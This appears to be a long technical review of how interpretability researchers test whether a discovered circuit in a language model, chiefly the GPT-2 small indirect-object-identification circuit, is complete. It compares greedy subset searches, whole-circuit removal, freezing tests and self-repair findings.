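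Their procedure works with any method that takes a dataset and returns a list of components. A tester could apply it to the search for K, with the random seed fixed, to learn which members of K depend on a few unusual prompts. It would certify only that the answer is stable, so a worse K could still exist. If several subsets are almost equally bad, the search may return different ones on different subsamples, and the procedure would abstain even though each of those subsets shows that the circuit is incomplete.

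### Scoring the winner on fresh prompts

Chance inflates the highest score in a search. Suppose that the true gap is 0 for every K, and that the difference between circuit and model varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 2 logits. With 400 prompts, each measured gap has a standard error of 2/√400 = 0.1. The score for one K chosen in advance would average about 0.08, while the highest of 1,000 independent scores would average about 0.34, which could easily be mistaken for a small omission. Real searches compare overlapping subsets on the same prompts, so their scores are correlated and the inflation is smaller, though not zero.

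A greedy search selects in this way at every step. With ten candidates per step, ten steps per run and ten runs, it compares 1,000 candidate sets, even if the tester reports only five. A learned mask has even more freedom to fit the prompts, because it adjusts hundreds or thousands of numbers at once. Anani and colleagues argue that ordinary circuit discovery methods overfit their datasets in a similar way. On GPT-2 small tasks, including IOI, their certified circuits were at least as accurate as ordinary ones, with up to 80% fewer edges.

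When rescoring on fresh prompts, the tester should use a single K, or a short list chosen beforehand. Rescoring 50 sets on the new prompts and reporting the highest score would bring the bias back. Reporting the signed gap with a confidence interval is also better than reporting only its absolute value, which turns noise around 0 into a positive score.

Tests on new prompts should also use new replacement values. Wang and colleagues computed each mean from only about seven prompts per template, so a search can exploit chance features of those means as well as of the test prompts. Drawing a new reference set removes this advantage. Using new names in the same templates checks only for sampling error, while using new templates also checks whether the gap depends on the wording.

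### When a search finds nothing

Small gaps may only mean that the search could not reach the bad subset, as happens with the printed rule in the three-component example when every component is a candidate.

Hadad and colleagues measured how much a limited check can miss, although they varied inputs rather than K. They discovered circuits that stayed within a tolerance of the full model on sampled inputs, then checked the whole region around those inputs. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits, depending on the dataset, stayed within the tolerance throughout that region.

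If ten runs with different candidates all reach nearly the same maximum, that is some evidence that the search has found the largest gap it can reach, although runs can also agree because they all get stuck on the same plateau. If the maxima range from 0.3 to 2, more runs would probably find a larger gap.

A more direct check tests the search on an omission the tester has created. The tester deletes a known component from the circuit, such as a backup name mover, and runs the search on the smaller circuit. The full model still has the deleted component, so a suitable K should reveal a larger gap than the same K produces for the original circuit. Repeating this with different components, and with groups of them, gives a detection rate. If the search finds only 4 of 20 created omissions, finding nothing in the original circuit is weak evidence that the circuit is complete. Even a rate of 20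 out of 20 would somewhat overstate how well the search finds real omissions, because the tester can delete only components that researchers have already found, and the ones still missing are probably harder to detect.

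## Results for the indirect object identification circuit

### The discovery of the backup name movers

After tracing most of the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues noticed that every class contained several heads doing similar work. To check for similar heads they had missed, they knocked out all three name movers at once. These heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit, so the model should have lost much of its ability to choose the right name, but its logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.38.

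With the name movers still knocked out, the team searched again for heads with a direct effect on the logits. Heads that had contributed slightly before the knockout were now the main contributors. The two negative name movers also counted less against the right answer overall, and one of them, 10.7, now counted in its favour.

After the knockout, eight heads outside the existing classes had a direct effect above 2%, and the team grouped them into a new class, the backup name movers. They call this choice arbitrary and report that the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. Still, any heads just below the cut-off stayed outside the circuit, and several of them together could matter.

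Wang and colleagues' minimality results show how much the backups contribute when the name movers are off. The 26-head circuit scored 2.11 without its name movers, and 0.81 after the team also removed six of the backups one by one. Removing head 11.2 caused the largest single drop, 0.42. Before any knockout, this head mainly attends to the wrong name and raises that name's logit, so its role probably changes when other heads are off.

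The discovery showed that the methods used to find the circuit could miss heads that the model relies on after a knockout, so the team wanted a more systematic check than faithfulness.

### Scores for random subsets and whole classes

With nothing removed, the 26-head circuit's score equals its faithfulness gap of 0.46, which is 13% of the full model's average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues describe the scores for the ten random subsets and for each class of heads as small, and write that these two methods suggested the circuit was complete. They show the individual scores on a scatter plot but don't give the numbers.

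The minimality results supply part of what is missing, because they include the circuit's own score after the removal of six of the seven classes. (They don't include a score for removing the backups alone.)

| Class removed | Circuit's logit difference |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.62 |
| Name movers | 2.11 |
| Negative name movers | 4.07 |
| S-inhibition | 0.24 |
| Induction | 0.97 |
| Duplicate token | 0.60 |
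| Previous token | 1.31 |

If the incompleteness scores are small, the full model must score close to these values after the same removals. For example, it must do almost as badly without the S-inhibition heads as the circuit does without them. That would mean no head outside the circuit can replace the S-inhibition heads, even when the rest of the circuit is working.

The gap for the name movers is harder to call "small". The original knockout left the full model with a logit difference of about 3.38, while the circuit scores 2.11 without the same heads. The gap of 1.27 is 36% of the intact model's logit difference.

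Some of this gap may come from an inconsistency in the study. The table lists the intact circuit at 2.62, but a faithfulness gap of 0.46 implies 3.10, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. We can allow for this by comparing how much each network loses. Removing the name movers lowers the circuit's performance by 0.51 and the model's by 0.18, so the circuit loses 0.33 more. Adding this to the reported faithfulness gap gives an incompleteness score of 0.79, or 22% of 3.56. Under either calculation, most of the gap existed before the knockout.

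This class removal is also a weak test of the finished circuit. The team chose the backup heads by looking at which heads helped after the same knockout, so a reasonably good result was likely. The other removals are better evidence because the team didn't use them to choose the backups.

### The four greedy sets

The greedy search gave a very different result, with a largest incompleteness score of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. This percentage measures the distance between the two networks. The intact circuit also keeps 87% of the model's performance, but the match is a coincidence.

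A gap this large means that one network can still do much of the task when the other can't. Wang and colleagues don't give the two scores separately in the text, but if the circuit's score fell to 0, for example, the full model's score would still be 3.09, not far below its intact score. Chance selection can't explain the gap, because noise alone produced a maximum of about 0.34 in the earlier example with 1,000 candidate sets and 400 prompts, roughly a ninth of 3.09.

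The appendix lists four of the sets that the search found. The table below adds the class of each head.

| Set | Heads removed, by class | Number of heads | Number of classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Name mover: 9.9, 9.6; induction: 5.8, 5.5; previous token: 2.2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | Name mover: 9.9; negative: 11.10, 10.7; S-inhibition: 8.6; induction: 5.8; previous token: 4.11 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | Negative: 10.7; induction: 5.5; previous token: 2.2, 4.11 | 4 | 3 |
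| 4 | Name mover: 9.9; negative: 11.10, 10.7; backup: 11.2; duplicate token: 3.0; induction: 5.8; previous token: 2.2 | 7 | 6 |

The four sets have no scores beside them, so it is unclear which one produced the gap of 3.09, or whether any of them did. All four are much smaller than a typical random subset, which contains about 13 heads. Set 3 has four heads, so testing every subset of up to four heads would have found it without a greedy search.

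None of the sets contains all three name movers, and only set 4 contains a backup, so the large gaps don't simply come from repeating the knockout that led to the backups' discovery. Removing one class of heads at a time could not have produced these sets. Even set 3, which contains both previous token heads, also contains one negative name mover and one of the four induction heads.

Wang and colleagues found the sets hard to interpret because they mix classes of heads. However, every set contains at least one previous token head and at least one induction head, and these two classes together form one of the circuit's two routes for detecting a repeated name. Four random sets of the same sizes would all include a previous token head only about 2% of the time. This calculation overstates the evidence somewhat, because the pattern was noticed only after looking at the sets.

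One possible explanation is that heads outside the circuit also help to detect repetition, and supplement the route through the previous token and induction heads when it is damaged but still partly works. The outside heads do not seem able to replace either class completely. If they could, at least one gap should have been large, but removing all four induction heads reportedly produced a small gap, as did removing both previous token heads. A tester could check this explanation by removing the induction and previous token heads in different combinations, with and without head 9.9.

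The negative name movers appear in three of the four sets. Removing these heads improves the circuit's score, so their presence is surprising if the sets expose only missing heads that help with the task. It would be less surprising if the team used the rule in their appendix, which favours any large change in the circuit's score, up or down. The negative heads also respond to other knockouts, as head 10.7 did when the name movers were off, so removing them may change how the rest of the model compensates.

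Wang and colleagues concluded from these sets that the circuit is incomplete, writing that it "fails to pass the most challenging tests". They could not tell which heads outside the circuit were responsible or what those heads do, and they left investigating the sets to future work. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván see this as a general weakness of the criterion, which only involves removing parts of a circuit and so doesn't test whether adding a particular component would improve it.

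### Comparison with the naïve circuit

To test whether the extra heads made the circuit more complete, Wang and colleagues compared it with the 13-head naïve circuit. This smaller circuit contains the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, both previous token heads, two duplicate token heads and two induction heads.

| Test | 26-head circuit | Naïve circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness gap | 0.46 | 0.1 |
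| Random subsets | Small scores | Model does much better than circuit |
| Whole classes | Small scores | Model does much better than circuit |
| Greedy search | Scores up to 3.09 | Similarly large scores |

The naïve circuit may be faithful, scoring close to the full model, partly because its omissions offset each other. Leaving out the negative name movers should raise its score, while leaving out two induction heads should lower it. With the negative name movers off, removing induction head 5.9 alone lowers the larger circuit's score from 4.07 to 3.33.

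The naïve circuit fails the class test because, without the name movers, it has no heads left whose role is to copy the right name to the output. The full model still has its backups and scores about 3.38 without the name movers. If the naïve circuit fell to around 0, its incompleteness score for this one class would be about 3.4, larger than the highest score that the greedy search found for the 26-head circuit. Adding the eight backups fixes much of this, since the larger circuit still scores 2.11 without its name movers.

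The random and class tests therefore show that the larger circuit is an improvement, even though it is less faithful. It behaves more like the model under many of the knockouts that a researcher would naturally try. The greedy result shows that this improvement doesn't extend to every knockout.

The two circuits may differ in how incomplete they are, even though their greedy scores are similar. A maximum depends on a single subset, so it doesn't show how many subsets produce large gaps. It also becomes less useful for comparing circuits as it approaches the model's entire logit difference, because any two circuits that can be made to fail while the model still works almost normally will have similar maximum scores. To compare circuits, a researcher needs to know how common large gaps are, and the random subsets give some idea of this. The greedy maximum is more relevant for claiming that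 a circuit contains everything the model uses.

### Later tests of the circuit

No later study appears to have rescored the four greedy sets or identified which heads outside the circuit cause the sets' gaps. Some results from other tests of the circuit also suggest that it leaves out important parts of the model.

Variengien, who co-wrote the original study, later applied *causal scrubbing* to the circuit. In this method, the tester specifies which paths through the model should matter for the task, then replaces the information on all other paths with that from a different prompt. Variengien took the replacements from prompts with the same template but random names. When the test allowed every MLP to work normally along the circuit's paths, the logit difference averaged 1.85, or 50% of the original. It fell to 22% of the original when the test also restricted the paths through the MLPs.

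Both figures are far below the 87% from the original faithfulness test. Variengien gives two reasons for the lower result in the first experiment. Substituting information from another prompt does more damage than substituting a mean, and causal scrubbing checks paths instead of whole heads. In the original test, for example, a name mover could receive the induction heads' output directly, although the proposed circuit sends that information through the S-inhibition heads. Variengien still considers the circuit one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but concludes that many other paths matter too. The result supports the finding that the circuit is incomplete, but it doesn't explain the greedy sets, because the test removes no part of the circuit.

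Some of the circuit's edges also seem unnecessary, since Shi and colleagues found that they could remove about 20% of them. As they removed more, the circuit's faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell, which they link to components such as the negative name movers. The circuit can therefore have unnecessary edges in some places and still lack components elsewhere.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* comes closer to repeating the completeness test. The study fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI prompts and found a new circuit at each stage. After three passes through the data, the model's logit difference was 11.56 and the new circuit's was 11.50. But the study measured completeness only by removing whole classes of heads. The original 26-head circuit also did well on faithfulness and class removal, so these results can't show whether the new circuits would pass a greedy search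 test. Fine-tuning also changed some of the heads. Backup head 10.10 came to behave like an ordinary name mover, and its direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) starts with the published 26-head circuit and uses a greedy search for omitted heads that, when restored, make the circuit reproduce the full model's wrong answers. This is probably the closest follow-up to the original result, though it searches for heads to add rather than subsets to remove.

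#### Differences between prompts and models

The original scores are averages over 15 templates, and the model may not handle them all the same way. In the study's companion post, *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, the team wrote that the circuits for different templates probably differ in subtle ways. They cited the logit difference's standard deviation of about 40%, which they could not explain. In reply to a reader, they suggested that extra components might respond to the meaning of the object. For example, a bone could go to a dog, while a kiss makes a person's name more likely. The later adversarial search by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso fits this suggestion, since kisses were especially common among the circuit's failures.

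In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this kind of variation directly. They created several versions of the IOI task, with changes such as a third person or a passive sentence, and found a separate circuit for each. They then compared seven pairs of versions in GPT-2 small. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits worked well on the other version, and in the seventh, neither did. These versions differ from each other more than the 15 original templates do, so the result doesn't show that the templates need separate circuits, but it makes a single average harder to interpret.

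Even so, the gap of 3.09 is too large to come from a few unusual templates. If it came entirely from a fifth of the prompts, the average gap on those prompts would have to be more than 15 logits, over four times the intact model's average score. Scoring the four sets separately on each template would show whether some templates contribute much more than others.

The sets also describe only one trained network. In a study by He and colleagues, ten training runs of another language model differed only in their random seed. In one run, a single attention head was enough to carry the answer, while another run needed five, although the two models had similar accuracy (99% and 97%). Repeating the completeness test on a retrained GPT-2 small would therefore require finding a new circuit first, because head 9.9 might have a completely different role.

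## Removing the whole circuit at once

Many later papers knock out the entire circuit and measure how well the rest of the model does the task, instead of searching for the worst subset K. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the rest should fail. This test takes only one or two evaluations.

Removing the whole circuit at once takes little computation, which matters most for circuits made of small units. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) found circuits of individual neurons for ten string-editing tasks, such as reversing a sequence. The largest circuit kept 39% of the model's activations. They did not measure completeness. They wrote that tests like that of Wang and colleagues require a lot of computation for large circuits, and pointed to two papers that remove the whole circuit instead.

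### One subset instead of all of them

In one of those papers, Yu and colleagues measure the task accuracy of the circuit's *complement*, which is the model with the circuit removed, because they consider random samples of K unreliable. They want this accuracy to be low.

They are right about random samples, but their replacement tests only a single subset. Setting K = C in the original formula gives

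|F(C∖C) − F(M∖C)| = |F(∅) − F(M∖C)|

where F(∅) is the score with every candidate component knocked out. Whole-circuit removal does cover a case that random sampling almost never reaches, but it leaves all the other subsets untested. The argument also doesn't address greedy search, which exposed the IOI circuit's large gaps by removing only a few heads at a time.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* puts the result on a common scale:

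normalised score = [F(M∖C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

A score of 0 is best and means the complement does no better than a model with every candidate component off. A score of 1 means removing the circuit made no difference. If the intact model scores 3.56, the empty model 0 and the complement 0.89, the normalised score is 0.25.

Apart from its sign, the normalised score is the incompleteness score for K = C divided by the distance between the intact and empty models. It is negative when the complement does worse than the empty model. A score of −0.3 is a gap of 0.3 under the original criterion, because components outside the circuit are still affecting the answer, but a reader who assumes that lower is better would mistake it for an excellent result.

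### What "completeness" means in different papers

Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it responds to every knockout as the model does. In many later papers, a circuit is complete if the model can't do the task without it. A higher score for this second property means a more complete circuit in some of these papers and a less complete one in others.

| Study | Quantity measured | Best result |
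| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Gap between circuit and model after both lose K, for every K | Near 0 |
| Yu and colleagues | Accuracy of the complement | Low |
| *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* | Normalised score of the complement | 0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Distance between the outputs of the complement and the intact model | High |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Accuracy of the complement, which they call "necessity" | Low |

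A single paper can also use "completeness" inconsistently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* looks for circuits with low completeness, but later cites "maintaining high completeness" as an advantage of a method. It also uses the word for an unrelated property of its attribution method, that the total attribution stays the same from layer to layer. Readers should check the formula before comparing numbers.

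The distance that Chen and colleagues use has another problem, because it compares the complement with the intact model instead of the empty one. Suppose the complement still gives "Mary" a logit 3.56 higher than "John" but now gives "them" a much higher logit than either. The KL divergence from the intact model is large, which counts as a good result, even though the complement still distinguishes the two names as well as before. Chen and colleagues also report task accuracy, which helps identify such cases.

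"Necessity" is the clearest name for what whole-circuit removal measures, as long as it refers to the circuit as a whole. The model may need only one of the circuit's components, in which case removing the others would do no harm.

### What the test catches and what it misses

Whole-circuit removal works well when the model has a second, fully separate path. In the imaginary model with two identical paths, removing C₁ leaves C₂ to do the whole task, so the normalised score is 1, the worst possible result for this model.

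The test fails when the missing component depends on something inside the circuit. Suppose the output requires component d and either a or x, and a researcher has found the circuit {a, d} but missed x. The score is 1 when the network can produce the output and 0 when it can't.

| K | Working in the circuit | F(C∖K) | Working in the full model | F(M∖K) | Incompleteness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
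| ∅ | a, d | 1 | a, d, x | 1 | 0 |
| {a} | d | 0 | d, x | 1 | 1 |
| {d} | a | 0 | a, x | 0 | 0 |
| {a, d} | nothing | 0 | x | 0 | 0 |

Removing the whole circuit leaves x running, but x can't produce the output without d, so the complement scores 0 and the circuit passes. The circuit is also perfectly faithful. But removing only a gives a gap of 1, because the full model still has both d and x.

To expose a missing component, a tester has to remove the components that make it redundant and keep the ones it depends on. Removing the whole circuit removes both, so it can detect a missing component only if that component can contribute without help from the circuit.

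Chen and colleagues analyze circuits in which every gate feeds directly into the output. They show that the smallest circuit with the best removal score contains every input to each OR and each sum, but only one input to each AND, since losing one input is enough to break an AND. Faithfulness requires every input to each AND, so the two tests together should find every input in these circuits. In the example, the OR of a and x feeds into an AND with d, so the result doesn't apply and both tests miss x.

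Optimising a circuit for this test can make the omission more likely. Yu and colleagues use a three-part loss to train circuits that reproduce the model's answers, have a complement that gives every possible answer the same probability, and are small. The circuits {a, d} and {a, d, x} do equally well on the first two parts, so the loss is lower for {a, d}, which is smaller because it leaves out x.

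A circuit can also pass the removal test by including components that are necessary for almost everything the model does. In the example, {d} alone passes, although it fails on faithfulness. Something similar could happen in GPT-2 small, where knocking out every MLP after the first lowers the IOI logit difference to −1.1. If a circuit contained all those MLPs, its complement probably couldn't do the task, whichever heads the circuit included.

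### The naïve IOI circuit

The naïve IOI circuit may have this blind spot. It omits the eight backup name movers, which largely explain why the full model still scores about 3.38 without its name movers. Removing the whole circuit would also knock out all four S-inhibition heads, which the backups may need.

There are two reasons to expect this dependence. Four of the backups closely resemble the name movers, which rely on the S-inhibition heads. The model's choice between the names also seems to depend almost entirely on what the S-inhibition heads send. Wang and colleagues changed two signals in these heads' output, one for the repeated name's position and one for its identity. They found that the logit difference was close to

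2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × identity signal

where a signal is 1 when it is correct and −1 when it is reversed, and the identity signal is 0 when it refers to an unrelated name. With both signals at 0, the formula predicts a logit difference of 0. This is an extrapolation, because they never set the position signal to 0.

If the backups depend on the same signals, the model without the naïve circuit would score near 0, and so would the empty circuit. The naïve circuit would then pass the removal test despite missing all eight backups. This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues measured the signals while the name movers were working, and the sets they list for their completeness plot don't include the whole of either circuit.

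A tester could easily check this inference by knocking out all 13 heads of the naïve circuit from the full model, then repeating the test with only the three name movers off. A score near 0 in the first run and near 3.38 in the second would confirm that whole-circuit removal hides the backups. Restoring only the S-inhibition heads after the first run might not reveal the backups, because those heads depend on signals from the duplicate token and induction heads.

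### Results in GPT-2 small

Yu and colleagues compared several ways of finding circuits in GPT-2 small, two of which are in the table. ACDC automatically discards edges whose removal barely changes the output. DiscoGP, their own method, trains a mask over the model's weights and edges. The tasks are IOI, grammatical agreement ("Many girls insulted *themselves*") and factual questions about subjects such as capital cities.

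| Task | Method | Accuracy of the circuit alone | Accuracy of the complement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | ACDC | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| IOI | DiscoGP | 100% | 49.2% |
| Agreement | ACDC | 85.2% | 54.6% |
| Agreement | DiscoGP | 98.0% | 26.0% |
| Factual questions | ACDC | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Factual questions | DiscoGP | 98.5% | 0.31% |

The first row shows why a removal score means little without a faithfulness score. Removing the ACDC circuit for IOI leaves accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing between two names, so the circuit passes the removal test almost perfectly, but it can't do the task on its own either. The model apparently needs components from both inside and outside the circuit. The DiscoGP circuit has nearly the same removal score and does the task perfectly on its own.

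The agreement results show the problem with treating lower complement accuracy as better. The DiscoGP complement gets 26% right, so it prefers the wrong word on about three quarters of the prompts. If an empty circuit scores 50%, the incompleteness score for K = C is 0.24, compared with 0.046 for the ACDC circuit, so the supposedly better circuit does worse under the original formula. The preference for the wrong word may be slight, however, because a complement that gave it a probability of 51% on those prompts would have the same accuracy.

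The choice of knockout affects these numbers too. Yu and colleagues set removed parts to zero because they think replacement values from similar prompts retain too much information. On IOI, they measured the cosine similarity between the original signals on the model's edges and their replacements, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The average was 0.943 for the values used in mean ablation and 0.597 for values from an unrelated sentence. The high similarity is weak evidence that the answer survives mean ablation, because two prompts can share almost everything except the names.

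Replacement values that retain the answer can keep the complement working, which makes a complete circuit look incomplete. The opposite error can occur when the values disrupt unrelated computations, because the complement may then fail even if the circuit is incomplete.

### Results in larger models

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies the normalised formula to Llama 3.1 8B on a task where the model must choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars *have*". The study ranked MLP neurons by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of training prompts, kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit and tested it on 40 further pairs, using mean ablation. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and a normalised removal score close to 0, averaged over four versions of the task.

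This is strong evidence that the model needs something in this small set of 200 neurons, but it doesn't rule out substitutes that depend on some of them. A set of this size has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ subsets, and the removal score covers only one. The experiment also included only MLP neurons as candidates, so the test couldn't reveal a missing attention head.

Bayat Makou and colleagues (2026) report even more uniform results. In their copying task, the prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. They used ACDC to extract their 75 circuits, three from each of the five Pythia models under each of five conditions that differ in how common the words are. To remove a circuit, they replaced the signals on its edges with signals from a prompt that lacks the repetition.

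Removing the circuit left an accuracy of 0.0% for 69 of the 75 circuits and at most 0.44%, or one correct answer in 225, for the other six. The four larger models had scored at least 92.9% when intact, and random guessing over the whole vocabulary would almost never be right, so the circuits contain edges that the models need.

The same study shows why passing the removal test doesn't make the circuits complete. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits extracted under the same condition each passed the test but shared on average only 38.5% of the edges found in either. If two circuits are the same size, each lacks about 44% of the other's edges.

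The edges found under only one condition behave much like x in the example. By themselves, they gave 0% accuracy. Adding them to the core of edges common to all five conditions raised accuracy, almost as much on the other conditions' prompts as on prompts from their own condition. A circuit from one condition therefore leaves out edges that can help with its task, but removing that circuit also removes much of the core those edges depend on.

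A subset test could look for this omission by removing K, the circuit's edges outside the common core, from both the circuit and the full model. This would leave only the core in the circuit, and in Pythia-1.4b the core alone has an accuracy of about 0.12. If the full model still did well without K, the gap between the two would be large, even though removing the whole circuit gives a score of 0.

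### Statistical tests of the complement

Shi and colleagues test whether the complement's scores still depend on the intact model's scores. They score both networks on each prompt and measure the dependence between the two sets of scores. They then shuffle the scores across prompts many times to see how much dependence would arise by chance.

Two synthetic circuits with known mechanisms passed this test, as did a circuit for continuing repeated sequences in a small transformer. The IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits failed, so removing them leaves some information about the task in the model. A pass is less conclusive than a failure, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses a real dependence. The test also checks for independence rather than failure at the task, so a complement with a logit difference of exactly 2 on every prompt would pass even though it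 always prefers the right name.

They also compared each removal with the removal of 100 random sets of edges of about the same size, because removing many edges can damage a model whatever those edges do. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did significantly more damage than removing random sets drawn from outside it. When the random sets could come from anywhere in the model, this was no longer true of the docstring circuit.

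For the IOI and greater-than circuits, when the replacement values came from altered prompts, knocking out the entire model changed the scores less than knocking out the circuit alone. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality. A tester should at least report F(∅) beside the complement's score, to show whether the complement does worse than a model with every candidate component off.

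### When one removal is enough

Removing the whole circuit is a good first test because a clear failure shows that the circuit is incomplete without any search. The circuit fails if the rest of the model still does the task and the replacement values don't reveal the answer.

Passing the test is enough when the claim is only that the model needs the circuit. For example, someone who wants to disable a behaviour by deleting components needs to know that the behaviour stops on the relevant prompts, but doesn't need to know whether the deleted set contains every backup. A comparison with random sets is still important, because the deletion may have damaged much else, as it did in Li and Subramani's experiments.

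Researchers need to search over subsets of the circuit before claiming that it contains everything the model uses. This search matters most when the circuit works in stages, as the IOI circuit does, because a substitute for one stage will often depend on the others. It also matters when researchers want to use the circuit to predict what the model will do after losing only some of its parts.

The tester can run the greedy search backwards, starting with the whole circuit removed (K = C) and restoring one member at a time. For the 200 neurons in the Llama circuit, the first round would take 400 evaluations. That round finds only substitutes that can work with a single member of the circuit, so for a longer chain the tester should restore whole stages or remove one stage and keep the rest.

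## What a large score does and does not show

A large incompleteness score doesn't show how the components outside the circuit affect performance. The circuit may lack a component that works all the time, or a backup that takes over only after the knockout. The circuit and the full model may also have performed differently before the tester removed anything, or the difference may come from a component that doesn't belong in the circuit. These causes need different corrections, and a few extra runs are usually enough to tell them apart.

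### Checking for an earlier gap

The check that takes the least compute is to look at the score for K = ∅. For the IOI circuit, this score is 0.46 and the largest greedy score is 3.09. At least 2.63 of the larger score must therefore come from the knockout affecting the circuit and the full model differently.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) build this correction into their measure in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They compare how much performance the circuit and the model each lose when K is off, so any performance gap between the intact networks cancels out.

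This relative measure can't replace the original. In the backup example by Niels and Iván, the circuit {A} scores 0.5 and the model scores 1. Knocking out A lowers both scores by 0.5, so the relative score is 0 for every K, even though the circuit can't do half of the task. Niels and Iván acknowledge that a relative version passes circuits that are clearly incomplete. This is a good reason to keep K = ∅ in the definition, despite the overlap with faithfulness.

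### Telling a backup from a component that always works

To separate these two causes, the tester can *freeze* the components outside the circuit by recording their outputs in the intact model, then holding them at those values while knocking out K. A component that was already doing the task continues to do it, but a backup can't take over, because its recorded output comes from a run in which it was inactive.

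The table applies this to two earlier examples. In the first, the circuit omits one of two identical paths. In the second, the circuit is {A, B₁}, and B₂ works only when B₁ is off.

| Run | Second path omitted, K = {C₁} | Backup omitted, K = {B₁} |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit without K | 0 | 0.5 |
| Full model without K | 1 | 1 |
| Full model without K, outside components frozen | 1 | 0.5 |

Freezing leaves the gap unchanged in the first case and closes it in the second.

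Gong and colleagues ran this kind of test on GPT-2 small. Knocking out the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup name movers to the logits rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which confirms that their response was helping. This drop is smaller than the 1.11 rise in their contribution, presumably because later components adjusted to the freeze.

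The result also shows that the two causes can overlap. The backups contributed a small amount (0.57) in the intact model and more after the knockout, so a circuit that omits them lacks both contributions.

If an outside component passes on information from K, its recorded output still contains that information, so freezing it partly undoes the knockout. The model then scores well, and the tester may wrongly conclude that an independent path was working all along. Freezing outside components one at a time helps identify which ones restore the information.

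Measuring single heads in the intact model cannot replace this test. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can give the same results as an irrelevant component in every such measurement.

### A circuit that improves when it loses a node

Niels and Iván use another toy model to show how a surplus component can produce a large score. Node A does the whole task, two other nodes always output −1 and +1, and the final node adds all three outputs. A knockout here sets a node's output to zero. In the full model, the constants cancel, so the model gives the right answer and scores 1. If only one constant is present, the sum is wrong and the score is 0.

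Suppose a researcher proposes the circuit {A, +1}.

| K | Working in the circuit | F(C∖K) | Working in the full model | F(M∖K) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ∅ | A, +1 | 0 | A, −1, +1 | 1 | 1 |
| {+1} | A | 1 | A, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| {A} | +1 | 0 | −1, +1 | 0 | 0 |
| {A, +1} | nothing | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit fails for two choices of K. The model does better than the circuit when nothing is removed, but worse when +1 is removed from both, because the model's −1 is no longer cancelled.

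Deleting +1 from the proposed circuit {A, +1} leaves {A}, which is complete because it scores 1 when intact, like the model, and both score 0 without A. Niels and Iván find this counterintuitive, since "incomplete" suggests that something is missing. But {A, +1} is missing −1, and adding it would also make the circuit complete. The incompleteness score measures the mismatch between the circuit and the model, which either change removes.

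To check for a surplus component, the tester can remove each component from the circuit in turn and score the smaller circuit on the same knockouts. If the scores fall for every knockout, the removed component probably didn't belong. A component that lowers the circuit's performance can still belong in it. The negative name movers, for example, work against the right answer in the full model too.

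The example depends on zero ablation. Mean ablation replaces a constant output with itself, so it would leave −1 in place and {A, +1} would match the model for every K. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, so a perfectly constant pair can't explain their large scores. If the outputs vary slightly between prompts, mean ablation removes only the variation, and the damage should usually be small.

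The two constants also pass the minimality criterion, like the cancelling pair in Hadad and colleagues' exclusive-or example, so {A, −1, +1} counts as minimal. If the researcher treats the constants as a single node, the larger circuit is no longer minimal. Minimality therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides the model.

### The objection about additions

Niels and Iván also object that the definition never tests additions, but it does involve one kind. The full model without K consists of what remains of the circuit plus everything outside it:

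M∖K = (C∖K) ∪ (M∖C)

The incompleteness score is therefore the change in performance from adding *all* the outside components to the damaged circuit at once. The tester repeats this for different choices of K, so the test can expose a backup that makes no difference to the intact circuit.

The objection still holds for individual additions, because opposite effects can cancel when the tester adds everything at once. Suppose a circuit omits one head that always adds 1 to the logit difference and another that always subtracts 1. The score is 0 for every K, although adding either head alone would change the circuit's performance by 1.

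Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the circuit. The circuit can omit the two heads if it is meant to predict the model's performance after knockouts within the circuit, but it needs both if it is meant to list every component that affects the answer. A score of 0 doesn't guarantee that such a list is complete.

### How models compensate for knockouts

In *self-repair*, later components make up for one that has been knocked out. The IOI backups were an early example, and researchers have since measured how common the effect is and studied its causes.

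McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the answer's logit, and late MLP layers that normally reduce this logit reduced it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

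The balance between the two responses changed with depth. When an early layer was knocked out, other attention layers did more of the compensating, but by layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs. So even in this study, much of the effect came from weaker opposition to the answer rather than from heads taking over the lost function.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups might result from *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The same experiment ruled out this explanation, because DeepMind had trained the model without dropout and it still repaired itself.

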